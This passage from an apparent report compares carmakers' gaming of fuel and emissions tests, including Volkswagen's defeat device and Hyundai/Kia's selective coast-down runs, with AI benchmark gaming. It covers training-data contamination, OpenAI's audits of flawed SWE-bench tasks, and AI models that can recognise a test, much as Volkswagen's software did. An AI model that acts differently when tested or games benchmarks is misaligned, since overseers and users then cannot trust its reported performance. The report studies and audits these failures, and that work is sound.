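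| Laboratory | Use the instruments' tolerances | Permitted errors all favour the car |
| Laboratory | Use special driving techniques | Smoother driving within the permitted speeds |
| Laboratory | Fit parts made before series production | They may work better than the parts in cars on sale |
| Design | Tune the engine to the speeds and accelerations of the cycle | Best efficiency where the test measures it |

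These can each have a small effect and still produce a large gap, because the effects multiply. If five of them each cut the result by 4%, the official value falls by 18%, which alone creates a gap of 23%.

There is some direct evidence that preparation mattered this much. Transport & Environment cites 2012 measurements by TNO, which put cars through the official procedure without special preparation or use of the flexibilities and got results 19% to 28% above the official values. Neither driver behavior nor the unrepresentative driving cycle can explain this difference, because both results come from the same test. The measurements show the size of the effect at one time, but not its growth.

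Most of the methods in the table were loopholes, but a defeat device, which makes a car's emission controls work differently in a test and on the road, is illegal. Transport & Environment accused carmakers of manipulating the tests but warned that even gaps of around 50% did not prove that anyone had used a defeat device.

### How much of the gap the tricks explain

Tietge and colleagues used a study by the ICCT and the consultancy Element Energy to break down the 2014 gap by cause. Leeway in the laboratory test explained more than half of the gap, and leeway in the coast-down another quarter. Technology that performs better in the test than on the road accounted for about a tenth. Equipment that is off or only partly counted during the test, such as air conditioning, accounted for roughly another tenth.

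Transport & Environment expressed the findings in percentage points, which makes it possible to divide up the increase as well.

| Cause | 2002 | 2014 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flexibilities | 5 | 24 | 19 |
| Technology that does better in the test | about 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Equipment switched off in the test | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 35 | 25 |

On these figures, test flexibilities caused about three quarters of the widening. This estimate is the strongest quantitative support for the gaming view because it attributes the growth to specific practices and doesn't depend on timing. It also addresses the problem of technology, since treating stop-start systems as entirely legitimate would remove only 3 of the 25 points.

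But the numbers are engineering estimates based on published literature and discussions with testing experts, and nobody inspected the carmakers' tests. The total of 35% closely matches the gap that private drivers reported, but this is weaker support for the estimates than it seems. The ICCT had been publishing the observed gap since 2012, so the estimators knew roughly what their figures should add up to.

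The boundaries between the categories are also loose. The ICCT's laboratory category includes some of the ordinary difference between driving on rollers and driving on a road, which existed before the limit. The two accounts of the study don't quite agree, since 8 points out of 35 is nearly a quarter, not a tenth. Norbert Ligterink of TNO, a co-author of the 2015 report, also led the 2016 analysis that found no single sufficient cause.

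### Sharper evidence from Japan

Japan's tax rules allow the comparison that the EU's rules prevented. Each weight class has a fuel-economy standard, and a car qualifies for tax cuts if its test result beats the standard by a set margin. Under the rules introduced in 2009, the margin was 25% for a partial tax cut and 50% for a full exemption. If the standard was 13.0 km per litre, for example, a car needed a result of 16.25 for the partial cut and 19.5 for the full exemption. The full exemption was typically worth 50,000 to 100,000 yen over three years.

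A car that scores 16.2 and one that scores 16.3 probably have very similar technology and drivers, and they take the same test, but only the second gets the tax cut. If the gap between test and road performance came only from an unrepresentative test, it should be about the same for both cars, but if carmakers push results over the tax threshold, the gap should jump at that threshold.

*When tax incentives drive illicit behavior* (Tanaka, 2020) studied the gap around these thresholds. According to *Unintended Consequences of Japan's Eco-Car Policies* (Okajima, Okajima and colleagues, 2026), the gap increased by about 6% at the threshold for a tax reduction. This is better evidence of a response to incentives than anything in the European data, because it doesn't depend on what else changed over the years. However, the comparison misses gaming that benefits cars on both sides of the threshold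 equally, such as a carmaker preparing every test car in the same way.

Some gaming creates no gap between test results and field performance. Japan sets easier fuel-economy standards for heavier cars, so a carmaker can add a few kilograms to move a car into the next weight class. Okajima and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 kg reduces fuel economy by 0.1 to 0.2 km per litre, while crossing the boundary lowers the required figure by at least 0.5 km per litre. The car's test result can be accurate, yet the car qualifies for a tax cut it would otherwise miss.

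Outright fraud can leave a fairly small gap. In April 2016 Mitsubishi Motors disclosed that it had manipulated the coast-down data for four small models. *The Effects of Fuel Economy Misreporting on Consumer Welfare and Environmental Externalities* (Okajima, Okajima and Nakamura, 2026) reports that one version of the eK Wagon was advertised at 26 km per litre, later corrected to 23.6. The false data therefore inflated the advertised figure by about 10%, a much smaller effect than the one the ICCT attributes to flexibilities in the European test. Only the advertised figure met the government's standard for 2020. Mitsubishi's investigation suggests that the company manipulated the data more as competitors improved their cars.

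### The same argument applied to AI

Reynaert and Sallee write only about cars, but their argument extends naturally to AI. Customers and investors use benchmark scores to compare models, so a higher score is worth money even if the model is no more useful, and training for the test can be cheaper than making a better model. On this view, when scores rise faster than usefulness, the most likely explanation is that developers have been optimising for the test. Eriksson and colleagues take a similar position in their review of AI benchmarks. They list misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the systemic flaws of benchmarking, and argue that commercial competition shapes how developers use benchmarks.

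The carmaker model fits AI only partly. If no regulation depends on a benchmark score, λ is zero and a developer gains from gaming only when people believe the score. A company that tries several models on its own work before choosing one is hard to fool. But gaming an AI benchmark can take almost no effort, since a developer may only have to leave leaked test items in the training data.

The evidence from timing is also much weaker for AI benchmarks. The NEDC was in use for years before CO2 rules depended on it, which gives a baseline for the later rise. An AI benchmark may never have such a period, because developers can start advertising their scores as soon as it appears. The field data are weaker too. The 41-point rise in the Dutch study is nearly twelve times its standard error, whereas METR's estimate of how fast the gap in coding is widening is less than twice its standard error.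 OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks also suggest that some of the gap may come from faulty tasks.

The closest AI equivalent of the Japanese comparison is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which compares benchmarks that a developer advertises with ones it doesn't. The difference was not significant, but neither comparison can detect gaming that affects both sides equally.

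## The view that a widening gap shows an unrepresentative test

A carmaker can honestly reduce a car's fuel consumption and still widen the gap, if the saving is larger in the test than on the road. Supporters of the second view think the NEDC allowed large differences of this kind because it resembled real driving so poorly. TNO's 2016 study for the European Commission makes the most detailed case for this view. Ligterink and colleagues attributed the gap to four factors of similar size.

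| Factor | Examples | Growing since 2007? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions and use | Motorway speeds, cold weather, heavier cars and loads | No |
| Things the test leaves out | Air conditioning and other equipment | No |
| Optimised testing | Over-inflated tyres, taped seams, low test weight | Yes |
| Technology suited to the test | Stop-start systems | Yes |

### Two errors that cancelled out

From the 1990s until about 2008, Dutch drivers used 10% to 15% more fuel than the official values. TNO calls this gap accidental, even though a small, steady gap suggests a reasonably sound test. The NEDC test gave too much weight to idling and warming up, which raised the official value, and too little to driving at speed, which lowered it, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

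Idling took up 267 seconds of the NEDC, or 23% of its duration, but takes up far less than 10% of driving time on the road. The test also began with a cold engine and covered only 11 km, so the extra fuel used during warm-up had a large effect on the result.

Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so at 120 km/h on the road it is about 12 times as high as at 34 km/h, the average speed of the NEDC. Cold weather raises it further, because air is about 6% denser at 5 °C than at 23 °C, the temperature to which engineers corrected the coast-down results.

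Stop-start systems reduced the first error but not the second. Suppose an engine burns 0.7 litres an hour while idling. Idling then uses 0.47 litres per 100 km over the NEDC, but only 0.12 on the road if the car averages 60 km/h and stands still for a tenth of the time. A system that eliminated all idling would therefore save four times as much fuel per kilometre in the test as on the road. If the car had an official value of 6.0 litres per 100 km and used 6.9 on the road before the system was fitted, its gap would rise from 15% to 23%, even though it would use less fuel on the road. Real systems save less than this, partly because drivers are slower than a test operator to shift into neutral when they stop.

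Smaller engines have a similar effect. At the low speeds of the NEDC, losses inside the engine account for much of the fuel used, so a light car with a small engine does well. At a constant motorway speed, most of the energy goes into pushing air aside, so the same car has little advantage.

Cars also changed for reasons unrelated to the test. The Volkswagen Golf weighed 855 to 920 kg in 1990 and 1,125 to 1,210 kg by the time of the study, and its engines had become more powerful. Larger engines typically have larger internal losses, so carmakers could improve their test results more with turbochargers, hybrid drives and other technology that reduces these losses.

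### How much TNO concedes

An unrepresentative test can't widen the gap by itself if neither the test nor the cars change. Weather and motorway driving help explain why there is a gap, but TNO left factors like the weather out of its explanation of the growth because they had changed little. The growth came from the last two factors in the table, one of which, optimised testing, is gaming.

In the Dutch data, the gap grew from about 12% in 2008 to 40% in 2014. If the two factors contributed equally, optimised testing caused about 14 of the 28 percentage points. The dispute between the first two views is about the technology that caused the other 14. TNO says that the EU's CO2 targets partly drove carmakers to adopt this technology, so it largely agrees with Reynaert and Sallee about the incentive.

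Half is still less than the three quarters of the growth that the ICCT's 2015 breakdown attributed to test flexibilities. TNO used a different method, relying on data for the whole fleet rather than evidence about particular models, because a trick that some carmakers use on some cars may not be typical. This keeps the worst cases from distorting the estimate, but TNO therefore inferred the effect of test preparation without observing it.

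The change of test in 2018 provides a partial check on this view. TNO had expected three features of the WLTP to narrow the gap: higher speeds, a higher test weight and stricter rules on tyres. It estimated that they accounted for less than half of the gap. The new test removed nearly three quarters of it, which means that much of the gap depended on the test. But only the higher speeds make the driving cycle more realistic, while the rules on weight and tyres also close loopholes. Both views imply that the gap would fall, so the fall doesn't favour either.

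### The carmakers' defence

In response to the ICCT's 2024 report, ACEA, the European carmakers' association, said that laboratory tests exist mainly to let customers compare cars, and that everyone has always understood that driving on the road may differ. Fuel consumption on the road depends on traffic, terrain, weather, load and the driver. The response, quoted in e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, a reprint of a Euractiv article, makes no concession about optimised testing.

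These points are true, but they don't explain the pattern in the data. If the test were representative, variation between drivers would spread road consumption around the official value, but TNO found that road consumption is almost always higher. Variation also doesn't produce a trend unless driving itself changes.

The argument about comparison holds only if the gap is similar for all cars. A car with an official value of 120 g/km and a gap of 26% emits 151 g/km on the road. One with an official value of 125 g/km and a gap of 15% emits 144 g/km, so a buyer who compared the official values would choose the car that emits more. A widening gap also makes comparisons between a new car and an older one less reliable.

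ACEA had a stronger case about the data. It argued that drivers' own records were "not fully representative" and that the only official source was the on-board meters, which had too short a history to show a trend. The ICCT later lowered its estimate of the gap's growth, which supports ACEA's doubts, although the meters show a larger gap than the drivers' records did.

### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

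Plug-in hybrids are the best example for this view because their gap is enormous and its main cause is in the published rules. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and a petrol or diesel engine for when the battery is empty. The laboratory can measure emissions in each mode but can't measure how often owners will charge the car. The rules therefore assume a share of electric driving, the utility factor, which rises with the car's electric range:

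official value = U × (emissions in battery mode) + (1 − U) × (emissions in engine mode)

Here U is the utility factor. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 g/km on petrol. Its official value is 40 g/km if the assumed electric share is 75%, and 120 g/km if the share is 25%.

If battery mode counts as zero and the engine emits the same in the test as on the road, the gap depends only on the assumed share U and the actual share A:

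gap = (1 − A) / (1 − U) − 1

Suppose owners drive 25% of the distance on electricity. With an assumed share U of 82.5%, the gap is 329%, and with 85% it is 400%. Raising the assumption by 2.5 percentage points widens the gap by 71 points, even though how owners drive hasn't changed. When U is close to 1, the official value is so small that the percentage gap is extremely sensitive to changes in U.

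According to Díaz and colleagues, the gap for plug-in hybrids was 265% for cars registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023, against 18% to 19% for other cars with combustion engines. The gap arose mainly because the test overestimated how much plug-in hybrids were driven on electricity. As with other cars, the sample shrank, from 54% of registered plug-in hybrids to 16%, so some of the growth in the gap may reflect which cars had reported.

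Transport & Environment, or T&E, calculated averages from the EEA's data for the two latest years.

| Year of registration | Official value (g/km) | Road value (g/km) | Excess (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 138 | 110 | about 390% |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 | 121 | about 500% |

About three quarters of the last increase in the percentage gap came from the fall in the official value. If road emissions had stayed at 138 g/km while the official value fell to 24, the gap would still have reached 475%. Measured in grams, the excess grew by 11 g/km, of which 7 came from higher emissions on the road and only 4 from the lower official value. The headline that plug-in hybrids went from five to six times their official emissions in a year is therefore correct, but it makes the change on the road look much larger than it was.

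The official values also fail at the purpose ACEA gives for them. Combustion cars registered in 2024 emitted 169 g/km of CO2 on the road, 19% more than their official values, which implies an official value of about 142 g/km. A buyer comparing official values would expect a plug-in hybrid to emit 83% less CO2 than a combustion car, but on the road it emitted only 14% less.

None of this requires a carmaker to prepare a test car or hide anything. An inspector could repeat every test, get the same results and still find a gap of 500%. Mitsubishi's fraud inflated its advertised fuel economy by only about 10%. The size of a gap is therefore a very poor guide to whether anyone has cheated.

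### Whether carmakers exploit the assumption

The obvious reply is that carmakers can knowingly profit from a generous rule without breaking it. LeRaffl puts the EU-wide limit on average official emissions at 93.6 g/km for 2025 to 2029, with adjustments for each carmaker. The penalty is €95 per g/km above the limit for every new car registered. Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars a year and a tenth are plug-in hybrids, roughly their share of the EU market. Rating those hybrids at 24 g/km instead of 145 g/km lowers the carmaker's average by 12.1 g/km. If it would otherwise exceed its limit by at least that much, the lower rating saves it €1.15 billion a year in penalties.

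The industry knows that the assumption is valuable. In the 2026 letter *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, the European car and supplier industries asked the president of the European Commission to freeze the factor. InfluenceMap's *European Automotive Industry Seeks to Carve Out a Long-Term Role* lists lobbying on the subject in 2025, including by Toyota and the parts supplier Valeo.

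Lobbying to keep a favourable rule is different from gaming the test, though it has a similar effect on the official value. Even if a widening gap shows that a test is unrepresentative, the product's makers may have helped to keep it that way. It is harder to judge whether the cars themselves are an attempt to exploit the rule. A larger battery lowers the official value, but it also lets an owner who charges regularly drive further on electricity. The average figures for 2024 give little sign of that benefit, since the official value fell by about 15% while road emissions rose by 5%.

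### The 2025 correction and the postponed second one

The EU adopted two corrections to the utility factor, one for 2025 and another for 2027. T&E's analysis of the Commission's draft, *Making PHEVs count*, forecast that a gap of 25 g/km would remain until the second correction. The excess of 121 g/km for cars registered in 2024 doesn't test that forecast, because those cars came before the first correction.

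The second correction was due to start on 29 November 2026 for newly approved models. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing it. Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026) reports that the delay would last until 1 January 2030 and cover plug-in hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km. The Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer ranges. The German car industry association, the VDA, welcomed the proposal, and T&E had argued against any cancellation.

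The proposal would keep the 2025 assumptions until the end of 2029 and apply retroactively from 29 November, according to Business Quarter's *EU proposes delay to hybrid emissions changes* (2026). From 2030, the Commission plans to update the utility factor regularly from data on actual driving. A committee of national representatives is due to vote on the proposal on 8 December 2026, and member states and the European Parliament can still object.

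Negotiations on the EU's wider CO2 targets could keep the utility factor important for longer. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026) reports that the Parliament's Environment Committee voted 48 to 30 to lower the 2035 reduction target for new cars from 100% to 87.5%. The existing target would in effect end sales of new plug-in hybrids in 2035, but the Commission has proposed letting them continue.

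### The same view of AI benchmarks

Supporters of this view argue that AI benchmarks measure something other than usefulness, so a gap would appear even if every developer were honest. In *Position*, a paper on clinical AI for the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can identify promising models but can't justify using them on patients. Many models with top scores failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores brought real clinical benefits. Gaming could explain why high scorers failed, but not why modest scorers succeeded. If both are common, the benchmarks must fail to measure something that matters in the clinic.

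An earlier ICML position paper, *Position* (2025) by Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, criticised medical benchmarks for relying on licensing exam questions and called for evidence that the benchmarks represent real clinical tasks.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) splits a gap into parts, much as TNO did for cars. It reanalyses a trial in which language models identified the right medical condition in 95% of cases when working alone from a complete description, but members of the public using the models did so in 34%.

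| Conditions | Correct | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete description written by doctors | 95% | |
| Single message written by a patient | 83% | 12 |
| Conversation of several messages | 64% | 19 |
| Real users make the final decision | 34% | 30 |

A benchmark with realistic conversations could capture the first two falls, which make up about half of the gap. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark could capture the last fall, because it depends on what people do with the answers. The split is approximate, since changing the conditions in a different order could change the sizes of the first two falls, and they don't expect the numbers to hold elsewhere. But gaming is an unlikely explanation for this gap, because doctors wrote the cases and the same cases produced both the high result and the low one.

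Raman and colleagues contrast healthcare with coding, where developers can test a model's work in a closed environment. METR's study suggests that the two fields differ less than this contrast implies, because maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the automated tests.

The trial explains why a gap exists, but for the gap to widen, models would have to improve faster on what the benchmark measures than on what users need. If new models became better at diagnosing from a complete description but no better at asking patients for missing details, scores would rise while patients' results stayed the same. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because developers use benchmark results to decide what to improve.

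*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) extends the argument to 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law, and identifies three recurring problems. Sometimes the benchmark measures the wrong thing. One healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs, and at the same score Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Sometimes the benchmark measures too early. Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over a few weeks, but the evidence for a lasting benefit is weak. And sometimes a good average hides poor results for one group, as when personalised learning software helps weaker students less.

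The cases show that a gap can arise in many ways without gaming, but they don't show how often this happens. Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they searched for the cases or chose them. They collected published examples in which something had gone wrong or seemed likely to, which excluded systems that worked as well as their scores suggested. Several cases, including a score for predicting reoffending and alarms in intensive care, don't involve generative AI, the paper's subject. Others describe plausible risks, such as AI summaries weakening students' memory, rather than measured failures. The number of cases is also inconsistent, given as 28 in the abstract and 24 in the heading of the table that lists them.

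Mondal and Bhardwaj don't rule out gaming either. They say contamination and optimisation for saturated benchmarks make all three problems worse. Their position is close to TNO's on cars, which attributes much of the gap to an unsuitable test and much of the gap's growth to carmakers' efforts to score well on it.

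## The view that only direct inspection can establish gaming

If gaming and an unsuitable test can both widen a gap, an observer can't tell from its size how much each contributed. Supporters of this view therefore treat a widening gap only as a reason to inspect the product, the test and how the maker ran it.

Their best-known case is the Volkswagen diesel scandal, which concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx), not fuel consumption. These exhaust gases contribute to smog and respiratory illness.

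### The 2014 road tests

The Joint Research Centre found that European diesel cars emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of NOx on the road. The ICCT then hired West Virginia University to test diesels in the United States, where the limits were stricter. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported on three cars, labeled Vehicles A, B and C. A and B were Volkswagens, as WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed, and C was a BMW.

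The researchers loaded each car with a portable emissions measurement system that measured the concentration of NOx in the exhaust, while a flow meter measured how much exhaust left the car each second. Multiplying the two gives the grams of NOx emitted each second. Dividing the trip's total by its distance gives grams per kilometre. For example, a car that emits 0.01 grams a second at 36 km/h emits 1 gram per kilometre, about 23 times the US limit of 0.043.

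The researchers checked the portable system by running it alongside the instruments in a California state laboratory, with Vehicle B on the rollers. It measured 0.015 g/km on the US test cycle, compared with the laboratory's 0.018, and 0.035 g/km on the NEDC, compared with 0.037. Both readings were slightly low, so the system did not overstate the emissions.

The table gives average NOx emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

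| Vehicle | Laboratory | Motorway | Los Angeles streets | Mountain road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.5 | 14 | 23 | 35 |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.4 | 8 | 19 | 16 |
| C (BMW) | not tested | 1.1 | 1.6 | 9.5 |

Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent causes. A diagnostic scan found no fault codes, and both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, so a breakdown was unlikely. None of the cars had gone much beyond 15,000 miles, too few for the catalysts to have worn out. The road trips began with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions, and different drivers took turns on the repeated routes. Vehicle A emitted 19% to 97% more NOx on trips when its particle filter was cleaning itself, far too little to explain a 35-fold excess.

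They did not conclude that anyone had cheated. Vehicles B and C both injected urea into the exhaust to break down NOx, and the difference between them might have come from an undersized catalyst in B, or from a decision to inject less urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. A large excess also proves little by itself. The BMW emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, yet a year after the scandal broke, Volkswagen was still the only carmaker accused of using defeat devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act*.

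### From the road tests to the admission

The results prompted investigations by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB). Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem that it said it could fix with a voluntary recall. Repeating the official test could not explain the results, because the cars passed it. The Congressional Research Service explains that only non-standard tests could reveal what the software was doing.

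The regulators demanded an explanation, and on 3 September 2015 (CARB's 2015 letter to the company), nearly 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted to using a defeat device. The software detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only then. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, and about 482,000 had been sold in the United States, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

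Road measurements were not enough partly because of how US law defines a defeat device. The law allows software that adjusts a car's emission controls, but carmakers must describe and justify it when they apply for approval. Such software counts as a defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving without an accepted reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen accepted this definition in its 2017 plea agreement with the Department of Justice. A road test can show that the controls work badly, but not whether the carmaker had an accepted reason.

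The clearest evidence of intent came from inside Volkswagen. After the road tests became public, a manager who dealt with US regulators wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." Automotive Fleet quoted the message from the criminal complaint against the manager.

Inspection led to further discoveries. After the admission, the EPA tested all 2015 and 2016 model-year diesel cars, and in November it accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its 3-litre engines too. The company then acknowledged that every 3-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 contained one, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

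### Why the fuel gap would have missed it

The same road tests also measured CO2. On the three routes in the table, Vehicle A, which had the worst NOx emissions, emitted on average 8% less CO2 than its official US label, Vehicle B 1% less and the BMW 6% less. A few trips give only a rough comparison, and the US label already allows for fast driving, cold weather and air conditioning. But these CO2 figures would not have led an investigator to suspect Volkswagen.

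The fraud may even have narrowed the gap between official and real-world fuel economy. Some NOx controls use extra fuel, and the magazine Consumer Reports found that two Volkswagen diesels had noticeably worse fuel economy with the controls fully on. The official test therefore measured the cars in a less economical state than the one owners drove them in.

A gap can reveal gaming only of the quantity it measures, and even then the effect may be too small to notice. An enormous gap in NOx emissions started the investigation of Volkswagen's diesels. During that investigation, regulators found that some of the company's petrol cars changed gear differently during the test, which improved their fuel economy there but not in normal driving. But the corrections in EPA's *Fuel Economy Label Updates* were small. One version of the 2013 Audi A8L went from 16 to 15 miles per gallon, which means it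 used about 7% more fuel, and the combined rating of some other models did not change after rounding. Software had gamed the fuel test, but the effect was no larger than the differences that a change in the mix of drivers can produce.

### Hyundai and Kia

In 2012 the EPA repeated the coast-down test on production cars from many manufacturers. Several Hyundai and Kia models slowed down faster than the companies had reported, which meant the laboratory rollers had applied too little resistance.

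The EPA then examined how the companies had done their own tests. The EPA's *Hyundai and Kia Clean Air Act Settlement* (2014) reports that they tested only at temperatures that helped the cars roll further and prepared the tyres for the best results. They also selected favourable runs instead of averaging them all, and in some cases relied mainly on runs with a tailwind.

Most of the resulting corrections were modest. The highway rating of the automatic Hyundai Elantra fell from 40 to 38 miles per gallon. The largest correction was to a version of the Kia Soul, which fell from 35 to 29, so it used 21% more fuel per mile than advertised. In 2014 Hyundai and Kia agreed to pay a $100 million penalty and gave up emission credits worth an estimated $200 million or more, in a settlement covering about 1.2 million cars.

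Hyundai and Kia blamed "procedural errors" in 2012 and denied breaking the law in their 2014 settlement with the EPA and CARB. But reporting the most flattering runs is gaming whether or not it is illegal, so the audit established the gaming without establishing intent.

Ford made similarly large corrections after telling the EPA that it had underestimated factors such as air resistance and tyre friction. The Lincoln MKZ Hybrid's rating fell from 45 to 38 miles per gallon, which means 18% more fuel over the same distance. An outsider looking only at the corrected ratings could not have distinguished Ford's mistake from the favourable selection at Hyundai and Kia.

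Repeating the test exposed the inflated results at Hyundai and Kia because they came from how the companies had prepared and selected their tests. It would not have exposed Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently whenever they were tested. The same problem arises with AI models that can recognise a test.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Inspecting an AI benchmark means checking whether the grader marks answers correctly and whether the solutions were in the models' training data. In February 2026 OpenAI did both for SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark.

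OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the problem doesn't specify | 35.5% | Correct solutions fail |
| Tests check for features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% | Correct solutions fail |
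| Other | 5.1% | Varies |

In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description didn't mention. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests checked the fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to these hard problems. The 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Even 16% exceeds the research group Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, given on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

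These faults lower scores, but OpenAI also found signs of contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that the model had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 received each problem with its human-written reference fix and had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered. It could change its approach after each answer. Another model judged how much new detail each answer contained, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

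All three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details of some problems. GPT-5.2 produced one fix from a short extract of the problem's description. Claude gave a four-line change, the file it belonged to and a comment beside it, word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini reproduced details of both the description and the fix.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems during training. It doesn't show how many points they gained, since OpenAI published examples but not the share of problems affected. It also doesn't show gaming, because a developer could have collected the public solutions by accident. To establish intent, an inspector would need records of how the developer chose its training data.

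### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI also audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, after the best score reached 80.3%. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running the tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task.

The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI based its estimate of about 30% and its decision to withdraw the recommendation on these counts. The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered weak tests the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

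Judging by the counts, weak tests can't explain every pass on a broken task. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests account for at most 69 of those. The other 36 or more had hidden requirements, misleading descriptions or similar faults that should have made them hard to pass. By the agents' lower counts, there were at least 26 such passes. The model may have inferred the missing requirements from nearby code or remembered the original solutions. OpenAI's earlier probes had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

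Neither audit used field data, and comparing benchmark scores with field performance might have missed these problems altogether. Suppose a model can properly solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks and succeeds at the same rate in real work. Overly strict tests lower its score by 10 points, but weak tests and remembered answers raise it by 10. The model still scores 70%, so there is no gap, even though a fifth of the results are wrong.

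Changes to the harness can also create a false alarm. When Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised its token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the same models scored significantly higher. Anyone comparing old and new scores with users' experience would have seen the gap widen. Only someone who examines the harness can see that Epoch AI also deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human solution, so that models can't look it up.

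### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants such inspections to accompany every published score. His rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", and the trail should include:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the tasks don't state
- what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
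- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

He would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for instance, advertised GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

Ganhotra criticises OpenAI's audits for not saying which tasks were broken. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones, and the top model failed 144 tasks overall. Its score on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70% (338 of 482), if all its failures were on sound tasks, to 100%, if they were all on broken ones. A list of the broken tasks would let anyone with the model's results calculate the exact score.

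An audit trail would make benchmark faults much easier to find, but it would not establish what a developer had done to raise its score. Developers sometimes disclose the risk of memorisation. The GPT-5.5 announcement noted evidence of it beside the SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a footnote about it to the results for Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders still can't inspect the training data, so they must rely on these disclosures, on probes or on new matched tests.

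### Deciding where to inspect

The practical objection to this view is that nobody can inspect everything. The EPA tests about 15% of car models a year for their fuel economy ratings, using pre-production cars that the manufacturers supply. At the time of the Volkswagen scandal, its surveillance testing for emissions covered only a few dozen vehicles a year, and the affected Volkswagens had been on sale since the 2009 model year.

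The road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating cost far less than the settlements that followed, but they still needed funding. West Virginia University proposed a budget of $193,662 and received $69,387, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). AI audits also take a lot of skilled work. Five reviews of each suspicious SWE-Bench Pro task come to 1,430 reviews for one benchmark. OpenAI argues that AI agents now make such checks much easier, though an agent can examine only the material a developer lets it see.

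Field evidence can help inspectors decide where to start. High NOx emissions on European roads led the ICCT to commission the American tests. Krome (2012), in *Hyundai, Kia Will Reimburse Customers after Overstating MPG Grades*, reported that complaints from drivers led to the EPA's audit, although the agency mentions only the audit in its account of the settlement. The EPA does say it uses information from consumer groups to choose models for further testing.

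Luck also mattered in the Volkswagen case. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, later said that serendipity had "played a major role". Measuring the gap regularly could make the choice of targets less dependent on luck, provided the measurement covers the right quantity and is broken down by model. The EPA could not have used an industry average to decide which car to take to the track.

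## Do AI scores fall on fresh tests of the same skill?

The three views differ on what to expect when someone rebuilds a benchmark with new items. Scores should fall if developers have fitted their models to the old items. They should hold if the benchmark is only a poor match for real work, because a faithful copy would be just as unrepresentative. Supporters of direct inspection can accept either result, since running a new test is one way to inspect the product.

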